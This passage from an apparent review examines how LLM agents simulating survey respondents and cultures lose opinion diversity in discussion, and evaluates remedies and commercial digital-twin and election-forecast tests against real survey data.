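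The most elaborate strategy, Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate (OBMRD), removes names from arguments, merges near-duplicates and brings back earlier arguments when one side has almost disappeared. Each agent then answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and its position moves only if both answers point in the same direction. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds also has to consider an argument for the opposite side.

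| Strategy | Average variance in round 10 | Runs with more variance than the untreated group (of 108) | Average round in which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | – | 2.84 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 | 3.88 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 | 2.85 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 | 3.64 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 84 | 3.95 |

(The last column leaves out the runs in which the variance never halved.)

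Every strategy preserved some variance, but none kept as much as the solo agents had. Most delayed the collapse by only about one round, and variance still halved in at least 84 of the 108 runs under each of these strategies. Private Anchor delayed the collapse only in agents' public replies. Their private replies lost half their variance as quickly as the untreated groups did.

OBMRD did best. None of its runs ended in complete agreement, and only five ended with everyone on one side. Its agents were also much more moderate, so the strategy did more than preserve the original camps. It lets an agent change position only when two answers agree, which slows any change, whether or not the arguments are good. The model that scored the results also helped to run OBMRD and Private Anchor, so their gains may be somewhat overstated.

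By the tenth round of discussions without Role-Grounding Reasoning, a text classifier could identify an agent's role only 18% of the time, against 16% by chance. With the strategy, it succeeded 74% of the time, but the groups in which roles became easier to recognize were not clearly the ones that kept more variance. Agents can evidently sound more like a nurse or a shop owner without disagreeing more. Likewise, a simulated Indian could mention cricket more often and still hold the same opinions as the other agents.

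### From job roles to cultures

None of the agents in this experiment had a nationality. Each received its position on the topic directly, whereas an agent with a country persona has to infer one. The two sides were the same size and held opinions that were far apart, while opinions in real countries differ less and overlap. The underlying language models were also small. The 44% and the 98 of 108 are therefore poor estimates of what would happen to simulated Kenyans and Germans.

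A study of cultures would also need a baseline in which each agent answers alone, because agents with cultural personas can also drift when they answer repeatedly. It would need a second baseline in which agents interact with others from the same country.

The two communities in the network are a little like two countries whose people mostly talk among themselves, except that they started with nearly the same average position, because Fadel and colleagues divided the agents without regard to opinion. In almost every run, the two averages were also close at the end. The experiment shows how disagreement disappears within and across communities, but it doesn't test whether two communities that start out different would stay different.

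The two studies also found effects of very different sizes. *Beyond Alignment* found a loss of about 5%. In Fadel and colleagues' experiment, the groups' average variance was 65% below that of the solo agents, or about 41% below when converted from squared to ordinary distances. Reading arguments may have a stronger effect than seeing numbers. The country agents also had more reason to keep their answers, since every prompt asked for the typical answer of a named culture, and their neighbors' views are no evidence of what that answer is.

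### The pull toward accepted facts

Agents may end up on the same side because the model already favors that side. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, tested this with questions that have a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 started with opinions spread evenly from −2 to +2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reacted.

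When the claim the agents discussed was false, their average opinion ended at −1.33, and the standard deviation fell from 1.49 to 0.60. When the claim was true, the average ended at +0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The agents were therefore better at rejecting falsehoods than at accepting truths. In one run, all ten agents started out convinced that global warming was a hoax but ended at −1.3. Averaging their initial opinions can't explain that change, since none of them had started on the side of the truth.

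Agents that answered repeatedly without contact with other agents also tended to move toward the truth. This suggests that some of what looks like persuasion is the model reverting to its default answers. The pattern held in further tests with GPT-4 and Vicuna.

Newer work finds a similar reluctance to argue against the evidence. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), agents were told to campaign for or against various claims, and they mostly did so when the claims were contested. But an agent told to promote a false claim about the MMR vaccine argued in 97% of its messages that the claim was false. An agent told to promote a claim about the health effects of 5G asserted it in only 7% of its messages.

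The pull toward facts can't fully explain convergence, because groups also converge on errors when most agents start out wrong. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), agents answered questions that had correct answers. When the initial majority was wrong, all the agents agreed on the wrong answer after debate 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

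Most survey questions about values, such as whether abortion is justifiable, also have no correct answer. Fadel and colleagues chose their four topics for this reason. The model may still favor one answer, as the discussions of bitcoin and veganism suggest. Opinions on other questions, such as whether trade raises wages, mix values with beliefs about facts, and a model that favors the experts' view would underestimate how many people reject it.

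Chuang and colleagues restored the disagreement with a prompt. When they told agents to believe only information that supported their existing beliefs and dismiss everything else, the final standard deviation was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones, close to the starting value. This instruction is roughly a verbal version of bounded confidence. A milder instruction preserved less of the disagreement. Fadel and colleagues gave nearly the same mild instruction to their 13 firm agents, and most of their groups still converged.

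### The pull toward agreement

Models may also favor "yes" over "no", whatever the statement. In *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 Llama 3.1 agents debate the statement that the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced one by one. Agents met in pairs. An agent that accepted the other's argument moved one step toward the other's position on a seven-point scale, and one that rejected it moved a step away.

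When half of the agents initially agreed with the statement and half disagreed, nearly every network came to agree with it within 20 to 40 rounds. An initial 70% majority in favor quickly won over the rest, while a 70% majority against remained dominant but didn't reach full consensus. Cau and colleagues call this asymmetry agreement drift. They distinguish it from sycophancy, a model's tendency to echo the user, because the agents moved toward the statement even when the majority rejected it.

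The experiment used only one statement, that the ship is still the same ship. The agents may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, or Llama may tend to answer that it's the same ship. Repeating the debate with the statement that it is now a different ship would distinguish these explanations. If the agents also moved toward agreeing with that statement, the first explanation would be right.

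Chuang and colleagues tested reversed versions of their statements, and their agents moved toward disagreement when the claim was false. Any general preference for agreeing was therefore weaker than their tendency to move toward the facts. The drift toward agreement also varies by model. Gemma 3 agents moved toward agreement even more strongly than Llama agents when Cau and colleagues told them how their neighbors' opinions were distributed. Without that information, they hardly moved, according to a revised version of the paper. The first version has only one run per setting, so its smaller differences deserve little weight.

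Conversations can also become friendlier as they go on, whatever statement is under discussion. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares the first three turns of conversations between models with turns 18 to 20. The average score for agreement with the previous message rose from 0.279 to 0.688, while the average rebuttal score fell from 0.157 to 0.061. Agents in a long exchange therefore read fewer objections as it continues, and a minority view may disappear because nobody mentions it any more. However, the scores cover only what models say to each other, not their answers to survey questions.

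### Who reads whom

If contact reduces differences, agents should stay more different when they meet fewer agents with other views. Yazici and colleagues found that disagreement faded faster and more completely in better-connected networks. Fadel and colleagues' results are less clear. Groups in which every agent read every other agent ended with less variance than groups arranged in a ring in 24 of 36 comparisons and more in 10, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers used the agents' own statements of their position. Agents in groups split into two communities had almost the same number of neighbors as those in the ring, yet the two-community groups lost more variance, so the loss doesn't depend only on the number of neighbors.

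Partial separation often isn't enough to preserve agents' differences. Cau and colleagues varied how strongly agents tended to be linked to others on their own side. In balanced groups, a strong tendency slowed the drift toward agreement but didn't stop it. Two camps lasted only when the sides had almost no links between them.

Agents may become more alike locally even when the population as a whole reaches no consensus. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) distinguishes agreement across a whole network from a state in which neighbors agree but distant parts of the network don't. In a multicultural simulation, countries could remain different while the agents within each country become more alike.

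### When agents stay divided

Not every model's agents converge. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars, repeating the same setup with six language models. The agents answered the same six survey questions in each of 20 rounds, and their opinions were measured on a scale from −1 to +1. In the "alone" runs, the agents had no discussion and answered the questions each round with a record of their own earlier opinions. The table gives the final standard deviation of opinions, which started at 0.47 for every model.

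| Backbone model | Alone | Discussion | Discussion with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

All six groups ended a plain discussion closer together than they had started, but contact wasn't always the reason. Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much when alone. Claude Sonnet 5's agents converged more when alone, so discussion preserved some of their differences. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart when alone, and discussion brought them together.

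The strength of the personas' views also matters. These agents had only mild leanings, such as a mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. In another test, five agents were strongly in favor (a climate scientist, for example) and five strongly against. Without discussion, every agent on the five models tested kept to its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, the agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still remained in two camps, but only 60% of those on Claude Opus 5 ended on their assigned side. Discussion therefore caused the strongly committed agents that changed sides to do so.

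When GPT-4.1's agents could choose whom to listen to, they mostly chose agents who already agreed with them, which helped keep the camps apart. Claude Sonnet 5's agents did this less, and the agents that converged most showed no such preference. Fadel and colleagues also cite work by Piao and colleagues in which networks of agents polarized and formed like-minded clusters.

Polarization was clearest when agents had group labels. Agents learned which camp they belonged to and what it stood for, and gave more weight to its members. GPT-4.1's agents then moved further apart, from 0.47 to 0.58, which Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe as outright polarization. But the same model's agents reached 0.60 without any discussion, so the labels may have kept the discussion from bringing agents together without driving them apart. When all agents started neutral, none of the tested groups split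 into camps.

The models ranked in much the same order when the topic was a four-day working week, so a simulation's result can depend heavily on which model it uses. Both topics were economic policies, and the labels stood for positions on them, whereas a nationality doesn't tell an agent which side to take. The agents in *Beyond Alignment* could see which culture each answer came from, and they still became more alike. That study did not include GPT-4.1, so it is unknown whether national labels would preserve the differences between its agents.

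## Methods for preserving cultural differences

Much of the variety that simulated publics lack is missing before the agents talk, so most remedies change the personas, the model or the final estimates. Methods such as native-language prompts, mixed backbone models and prompts that delay convergence need no human data, and each has brought small or uneven gains. The requirements of the other methods range from six published numbers per country to two hours of each participant's time.

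### Six published scores per country

Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, started from country scores in the Global Preferences Survey and used no individual records. They kept only the sign of each country's scores for trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, and positive and negative reciprocity (roughly, returning favors and punishing unfairness).

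Language models generated 658 scenarios, each with two replies, one showing more of a trait than the other. The more trusting reply counted as preferred for countries with a trust score of zero or higher, and the less trusting reply for countries with a negative score. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to tune a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 16 countries.

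They tested these versions on 23 World Values Survey questions without naming any country. On trust, all seven countries with a positive sign scored above all nine with a negative one, and the rank correlation with the original trust scores was 0.74. Ranking the seven above the nine, with random order within each group, would also give 0.74 on average, so the correlation is not evidence that the models learned anything finer than this split. The models could hardly have done so, since Mexico and Russia have negative signs on all six traits and therefore had identical training labels.

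Agreement with real respondents is much less certain. The models' trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the human answers (interval −0.22 to 0.77). Part of the problem is that people's answers in the two surveys did not clearly agree with each other either (0.39, with an interval that also includes zero). For risk taking, the correlation was 0.52 with the original scores and −0.04 with the human answers.

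The tuned models' answer distributions also matched the survey poorly. On average, 49% of a country's simulated answers would have had to change to match it, compared with 37% for an untuned model told only the country's name. The untuned runs were older and may have differed in other ways. The method can separate countries on a trait, but the signs contain no information about the size of the gaps or about disagreement within a country.

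### Personas from ten survey answers

In the audit by Chae and colleagues, detailed personas flattened the differences between countries, perhaps because the traits for every country came from the same list. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) instead bases each persona on one real person's answers to the ten cultural-map questions. Each answer becomes a sentence beginning with "You", and together these sentences form the persona. The prediction for each country is the average over its personas.

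A language model wrote the sentences, with instructions to word them so that they blocked wider inferences. For example, a persona who opposes homosexuality shouldn't automatically become conservative about everything else. Sentences written without these instructions led to larger errors, and so did giving the model the raw survey answers as examples.

The researchers tested twelve models on 35 other World Values Survey questions in ten countries. Nine of the countries lie at the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Japan and Sweden, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. Value personas usually came closer to the real national averages than prompts with a country name or demographic details. The improvement was largest for countries that the models otherwise simulated badly, such as Ghana. Adding the nationality to a value persona helped only a little, whereas in Wang's demographic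 personas the country's name accounted for most of the effect.

Because the models' default answers lean toward Western Europe, smaller errors for Ghana and Jordan probably also make the simulated gaps between countries more realistic. However, Abels and colleagues measured the error in each country's average, not the gaps. The method also needs individual records from every country it simulates, but not many, because most of the improvement came from the first few personas.

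The method works for questions outside the persona, but some of those 35 questions are closely related to the ten in the persona. An answer about the importance of God is a strong clue to the answer about the importance of religion, and an answer about signing petitions is a clue to the one about boycotts. Questions about trade or immigration would be a harder test.

Value personas increased the spread of answers within countries but still left it far below the human level. The researchers therefore added a calibration step, which changes the model's probability pₖ for the option numbered rₖ:

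new pₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(β × rₖ)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β then tilts it to restore the original average answer. Suppose a model gives options 1 to 4 of a question probabilities of 9%, 81%, 9% and 1%, for an average answer of 2.02. With T = 2 and no tilt, the probabilities become 19%, 56%, 19% and 6%, and the average rises to 2.13. With the tilt, they become 23%, 57%, 16% and 4%, which returns the average to 2.02 but raises the standard deviation from the original 0.47 to 0.75.

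The researchers chose T for each question using the human answers to all the other questions. After calibration, the spread of answers was much closer to that of real respondents. The calculation uses stored probabilities, so it avoids developers' limits on temperature and the risk of nonsense words. But like Ziaei's mixture of two models, it adds disagreement without identifying who disagrees.

### Training on whole answer distributions

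Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did without personas. They gave a model a question and a country's name, and trained the probabilities of its first token to match the percentages in the survey. The training penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

penalty = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the share of people who chose option k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The penalty is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so unlike preference training it favors the right spread of answers.

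The training data came from the World Values Survey and covered 46 countries and 150 questions. For testing, the researchers held back eight African countries, a second set of medium-GDP countries, and about 60 questions, many of them on politics. As a control, they also tested prompts that named a random country instead of the correct one. The table shows 1 minus the JSD for Llama 3 8B Instruct, so higher is better.

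| Test | Untrained | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

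Training helped everywhere, but more with new countries than with new questions. It also carried over to Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, where the score for ten familiar countries rose from 0.617 to 0.767.

Most of the gain from training remained when the prompt named a random country, about three quarters on familiar questions and 84% to 90% on new ones. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer such questions. That improves average accuracy and probably the spread within each country, but does little to preserve differences between countries. Cao and colleagues found that answers from all their models, trained or not, varied less between countries than the survey answers did. Training even reduced this variation in Llama 3 8B Instruct, although much of the original variation may have been error.

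These models were small, and stronger ones may need less specialized training. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples in its prompt, with a specialized system that runs on a laptop. On opinion questions from survey families that the specialized system had trained on, both put about 6.1% of answers in the wrong place. On new questions, the specialized system misplaced 4.7% and Claude 3.3%.

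### Correcting estimates with a small human sample

A researcher with the budget to survey some real people can use their answers to measure and correct the simulation's error. Suppose 60% of 1,000 simulated Peruvians support a policy. The researcher also asks 100 real Peruvians, of whom 48 support it, and then simulates those same 100 people. If 63 of these agents support the policy, the simulation overestimates support in this group by 15 percentage points. Subtracting 15 points from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 45%.

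Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this subtraction alongside a more cautious version with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (average of the large simulation) + (average of the real answers − λ × average of the same people's simulated answers)

When λ = 1, the estimate is the plain subtraction. When λ = 0, it is the 48% from the human sample alone. When λ = 0.3, it is 18 + 48 − 18.9, or 47.1%.

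The weight matters because the measured error of 15 points is uncertain. With 100 people, the human answers alone have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the simulated answers are unrelated to the same people's real answers, subtracting the measured error without a weight increases the margin to about 14 points, and the researcher would do better to use the human answers alone.

How much a simulation can add depends on how well it predicts individuals. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of r, and the simulated sample is very large, the best choice of λ makes the human sample worth

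1 / (1 − r²)

times its actual size. A correlation of 0.35 makes 100 people worth 114. The near-zero correlations that Wang found within European countries would not add even one person.

Krsteski and colleagues used three questions from American surveys, about how much people had eaten, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court. They applied four ways of simulating respondents to four fairly small models and used 100 human answers for the correction. The table shows the range of results across the four ways of simulating respondents, each averaged over the three questions.

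| Estimate | Error, as a share of the true average | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | – |
| Plain subtraction (λ = 1) | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Tuned weight | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

The largest gain was 14%, on the question about food. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates were accurate mainly because they relied on the 100 people. When the researchers divided 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting its estimates, the error was smallest with 20% for training and 80% for correction.

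A correction can also make a good simulation worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a South Korean survey in which people rated the accuracy of claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. They treated 74 of the 1,466 respondents as a pilot sample and simulated the others. The real average rating for false claims was 2.04. The correction moved one simulation's average from 2.02 to 2.11 because the pilot group was not perfectly typical. It improved a worse simulation, moving its average from 1.77 to 2.12.

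Choi and colleagues also trained a small model on the same 74 people. It reproduced the spread in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones better than any of the prompts did. It also reproduced how that ability related to traits such as age and trust in intuition, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1. But among conservatives the score was only 0.40, with a wide interval from 0 to 0.65. A model can evidently learn a pattern across a whole population and still miss how it works in one group.

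The same problem would arise if a researcher pooled several countries to calculate a single correction. In the earlier example of Flat, a pooled human sample with equal numbers from each country would show the same 60% support as the simulation, so the correction would be zero and the 40-point gap between the countries would still be missing. Krsteski and colleagues found that, within the United States, a single overall correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

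Correcting the estimates to restore the gaps between countries requires a human sample in every country for every question. Surveying 100 people in each of 60 countries would take 6,000 interviews. The correction changes only the estimates, so the agents' answers remain as biased and uniform as before. A researcher could in principle recover the whole distribution by correcting the percentage for each option separately, but agents that later talk to one another would still start from the wrong opinions.

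### Agents built from long interviews

The most demanding approach tries to make each agent answer as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the full transcripts as personas. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the agents matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for instance, a score of 85% means that the agents match 68%. Agents given only demographic details scored about 70%.

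*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives somewhat different figures, probably from a later version of the study. Interview agents scored 83%, agents with both an interview and survey answers scored 86%, and demographic agents scored 74%. The interview's advantage over demographics is 9 points in these figures, down from 15. The score on economic games was 66%.

Part of a high score like this comes from predicting what most people say, and when Ahn and colleagues removed that part in their tests, little remained. They did not repeat Park and colleagues' interviews, which may contain more useful information than survey answers. But their result is a reason not to read 85% as the share of a person's individuality that an agent captures.

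Interview agents are useful mainly because they can answer new questions. If a researcher needs only one answer, asking the participants directly is cheaper and more accurate. The method can't simulate people from a country where nobody has given an interview, and the American sample provides no evidence on whether it preserves differences between countries.

Interviewing as many people in each of the 92 countries and regions of the joint values surveys would take about 194,000 hours of conversation, in dozens of languages. Automating the interviewer wouldn't reduce the time participants spend. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) explores building agents without new interviews, using answers that people had already given in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe.

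### Structured debate and critical readers

Some researchers try to correct cultural bias during the simulation. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of five agents representing the West, East Asia, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. The African agent, for example, is a 30-year-old public-health worker in Nairobi. Each agent answers an everyday question on a topic such as food or festivals, reads the others' answers, and revises its own to seek common ground while keeping some differences. Another model then merges the five answers into one.

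The researchers asked 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese, and had other models judge whether each final answer favored a particular culture. With GPT-4o in English, the debate raised the average share of answers judged unbiased from 47.6% to 57.6%. When judges with different cultural personas voted, the share rose from 69% to 86%. Individual judgments varied widely, with one judge rating 11% of the debate's answers unbiased and another rating 99% unbiased.

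Merging answers into one is poorly suited to preserving cultural differences. A merged answer may suit a chatbot that serves people from anywhere, but a survey of simulated Kenyans and Jordanians needs separate answers from each group. Using one agent per region also leaves no variation within a country. Tan and colleagues did not compare the answers with any survey, so their scores do not measure average accuracy. In a test with a single judge, a third round of debate lowered the share of answers judged unbiased from 80% to 64%, which the researchers attribute to too much smoothing.

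Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing International Attitudes*, compared their agents with survey data. They simulated American views of China from 2005 to 2025 with 50 agents that didn't talk to one another. The agents' profiles combined General Social Survey records with accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Each simulated year, an agent saw 50 headlines about China, chose five articles to read, revised its views and answered Pew's question on how favorably it viewed China.

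Without intervention, the agents became far more negative about China than real Americans did. The researchers tried rewriting the articles in neutral language and, separately, having a "devil's advocate" model point out weak arguments and missing context before the agents reacted. The devil's advocate worked better, cutting the average error from 28.9% to 14.3% with GPT-4o. With the Chinese model Qwen3-14B, the error was still 24.9%.

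In a third version, the researchers swapped China and the United States in the articles, so the American agents read that their own country had done what China did. GPT-4o's agents were less negative than before, while Qwen's were so negative that the error reached 51%. Sukiennik and colleagues suspect that each model favors the country where its developers are based. They treat the swap as a test for this bias and don't recommend it as a correction.

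The devil's advocate brought the agents' average opinion closer to the real average, but the researchers did not measure whether it restored the spread of American opinion. The agents hardly ever answered "don't know", partly because all of them had to read about China every year. The simulation covered only one country, so it could not show differences between countries. It is also unclear whether the method would help elsewhere. It helped here because the agents started out too negative, and softening bad news in the same way could increase the error where a simulated public is already too favorable.

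## Simulated respondents in place of real ones

Companies already sell simulated answers to clients who would otherwise pay for a survey. Many of these products use digital twins, agents that each combine a language model with detailed information about one person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes interest in them from start-ups, polling companies, consultancies and large firms. Polling companies were looking into synthetic data by 2024, according to Bisbee and colleagues, who were then testing GPT-3.5.

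How accurate a simulated sample needs to be depends on whether a research team wants to use it to draft a survey, to supplement one it has already run, or instead of running one.

### Draft, supplement or replacement

Before interviewing real people, a survey team can try a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents to look for questions that produce odd answers and check that its software can handle the data. Verasight, an American survey company that has published a series of tests of synthetic samples, mentions such trial runs and faster polling among the promised benefits of simulated respondents.

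A client uses a supplement to estimate how people it has already interviewed would answer questions they weren't asked. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* imitates how some market research firms do this. The researchers started from 1,519 interviews with American adults. To predict how each person would rate Starbucks, they gave the model that person's answers about which brands they knew, how often they drank coffee and what kind they preferred.

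StatSocial, another American company, sells digital twins that are closer to a replacement for real respondents. They are based on data about more than 150 million US adults, and the company advertises them for testing advertisements and product ideas and for reaching audiences "traditional research can't reach". Results take less than two hours. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* reports an average error of 3.3 percentage points for the twins, compared with 5 to 6 for opt-in online panels, whose members sign up themselves, and 1 to 3 for probability panels, whose members are recruited by random selection. StatSocial promises "probability-panel accuracy" in the brochure, but 3.3 is just above the range it gives for those panels.

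The company measured that error against published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, according to StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*. A language model's training data may have included those results. Clients mostly pay for answers to questions with no published results, and the error on those questions could be larger.

Simulated results have also appeared in the news. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that the news site Axios quoted poll findings from a company called Aaru as the views of American adults. An editor's note later explained that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

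### Pew's test of digital twins

Pew Research Center, whose international surveys supplied most of GlobalOpinionQA, published its own test in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) examined whether digital twins with detailed profiles could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

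They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, the same researchers report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Both faults could have the same cause. Suppose every twin gives the answer most common among people like it. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, the simulation will show 100% and 0%, so a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If 80% and 65% support a different policy, the simulation will show 100% in both groups, and the gap disappears. Twins in actual simulations are less extreme, but post-training pushes models toward the most common answer.

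The example also shows why one simulation can exaggerate group differences on some questions and erase them on others. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, studied three leading models using ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models shrank or enlarged the differences between groups depending on the topic, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

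The survey's overall average, applied to every group, would have been more accurate than the models' group-specific answers. This matches what da Silva and colleagues found with World Values Survey data from five countries. The average again had the advantage of coming from the survey itself, but a client buys a breakdown by group to learn how groups differ, and here the breakdown made the estimates worse.

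Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This weakens the common argument that simulation can stand in for people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) tested that idea and found that performance fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Training data probably includes a good deal about Black voters and about Republicans, but much less by or about people who are both.

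Pew's evidence comes from the United States, which should be one of the easier countries to simulate. Much of the text that models learn from is about its people and politics, and Durmus and colleagues found that a model's default answers were closest to those of the United States and a few similar countries. A poor result there is a bad sign for simulations of Kenya or Peru. But it doesn't show which Kenyans a model would misrepresent, because party and race in America have no exact counterparts elsewhere. The direction of the error could also differ between countries. A model can exaggerate the strong, well-documented reputations of American parties, but it may have learned so little about the divisions within another country that it treats everyone there alike. Ziaei's models, for example, reproduced much less of the spread in answers in Nigeria than in the United States.

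### Two attempts at the 2026 midterms

An election is a good test because the result doesn't exist when the model answers. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) covers 14 competitive races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, with an estimate of how many people share each combination. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

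| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the two parties (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

An error of 8 points in the margin is an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. For example, if a candidate wins 52% to 48%, a forecast of 48% to 52% is off by 8 points in the margin and 4 points in each share.

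Much of the error was a lean that the races had in common. The square of the RMSE is the square of the average lean plus the variance of what remains, so removing the lean leaves

√(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the synthetic respondents

√(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the polls

The synthetic forecasts were therefore only slightly worse than the polls at distinguishing one race from another. Because the comparison covered 14 races and used preliminary vote counts, much of the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Verasight sells human surveys, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its researchers built the simulation with a recent model and fixed the forecasts in advance.

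The synthetic forecasts came close to the polls and probably cost much less, but they depended on real voters and real respondents. The personas reflected how people had voted two years earlier and how they described their party loyalties to Pew in 2026. A forecast calculated from those two sources alone, without a language model, would show how much GPT-6-sol's answers added. Starting from the 2024 vote may explain part of the lean toward Republicans, because they won that election and a model that underestimates how far voters have moved since then will favor them. The polls had a similar lean, however, so this can't be the only explanation.

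The researchers also compared their synthetic voters with group estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The synthetic voters got the direction of most differences between groups right (correlation 0.79) but understated their size. They were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, so the method worked best for people whose party already predicts their vote. The researchers say elections are arguably a best case for simulation, and most questions about public policy have no predictor as strong as party.

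In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives elections. Their personas had life stories, memories of important events and, in some cases, exposure to news. Each persona answered whether it would vote and for whom in stages modeled on psychological research about how people answer surveys. The researchers then estimated opinion nationally and by district, weighting the answers by the number of people of each type in each area.

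The simulation gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic details had been less favorable to the Democrats, so the added details moved the estimate toward the polls and then well past them. Personas that based their answers on news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those that saw none, although the uncertainty was substantial. The polling average also has error, and if the House polls leaned Republican as the Senate polls did, the simulation was off by somewhat less than 10 points.

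The two simulations erred in opposite directions. If a buyer had heard that language models lean left and shifted every result to the right, the House estimate would have improved but the Senate forecasts would have gotten worse.

### Familiar questions and new ones

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight tested a system of digital twins called THESEUS and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the question. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

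Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week, so a model can draw on many published results and plenty of commentary. But a client has little reason to buy a simulated answer to a question asked that often. A model has no such material for a question about a bill introduced in Congress last month. Supplying live news, using newer models and combining several models didn't solve this problem.

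Adding agents didn't help either. The average error was 6.8 points with 500 agents and 6.7 with 5,000. If the error came from random sampling, ten times as many agents would have cut it by a factor of √10, to about 2.2 points. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 1.4 points for 5,000 simulated respondents, far below the actual error.

THESEUS was least accurate on the breakdown by party. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the public as a whole. Errors for groups can cancel out in the total. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of a policy, and the two groups are the same size. A simulation that gives 76% and 22% is wrong by 14 and 12 points, but its figure for overall approval is 49%, close to the true 50%.

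THESEUS pulled every party toward an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different systems, questions and groups. But they mean a client can't know in advance which way a breakdown by group will be wrong.

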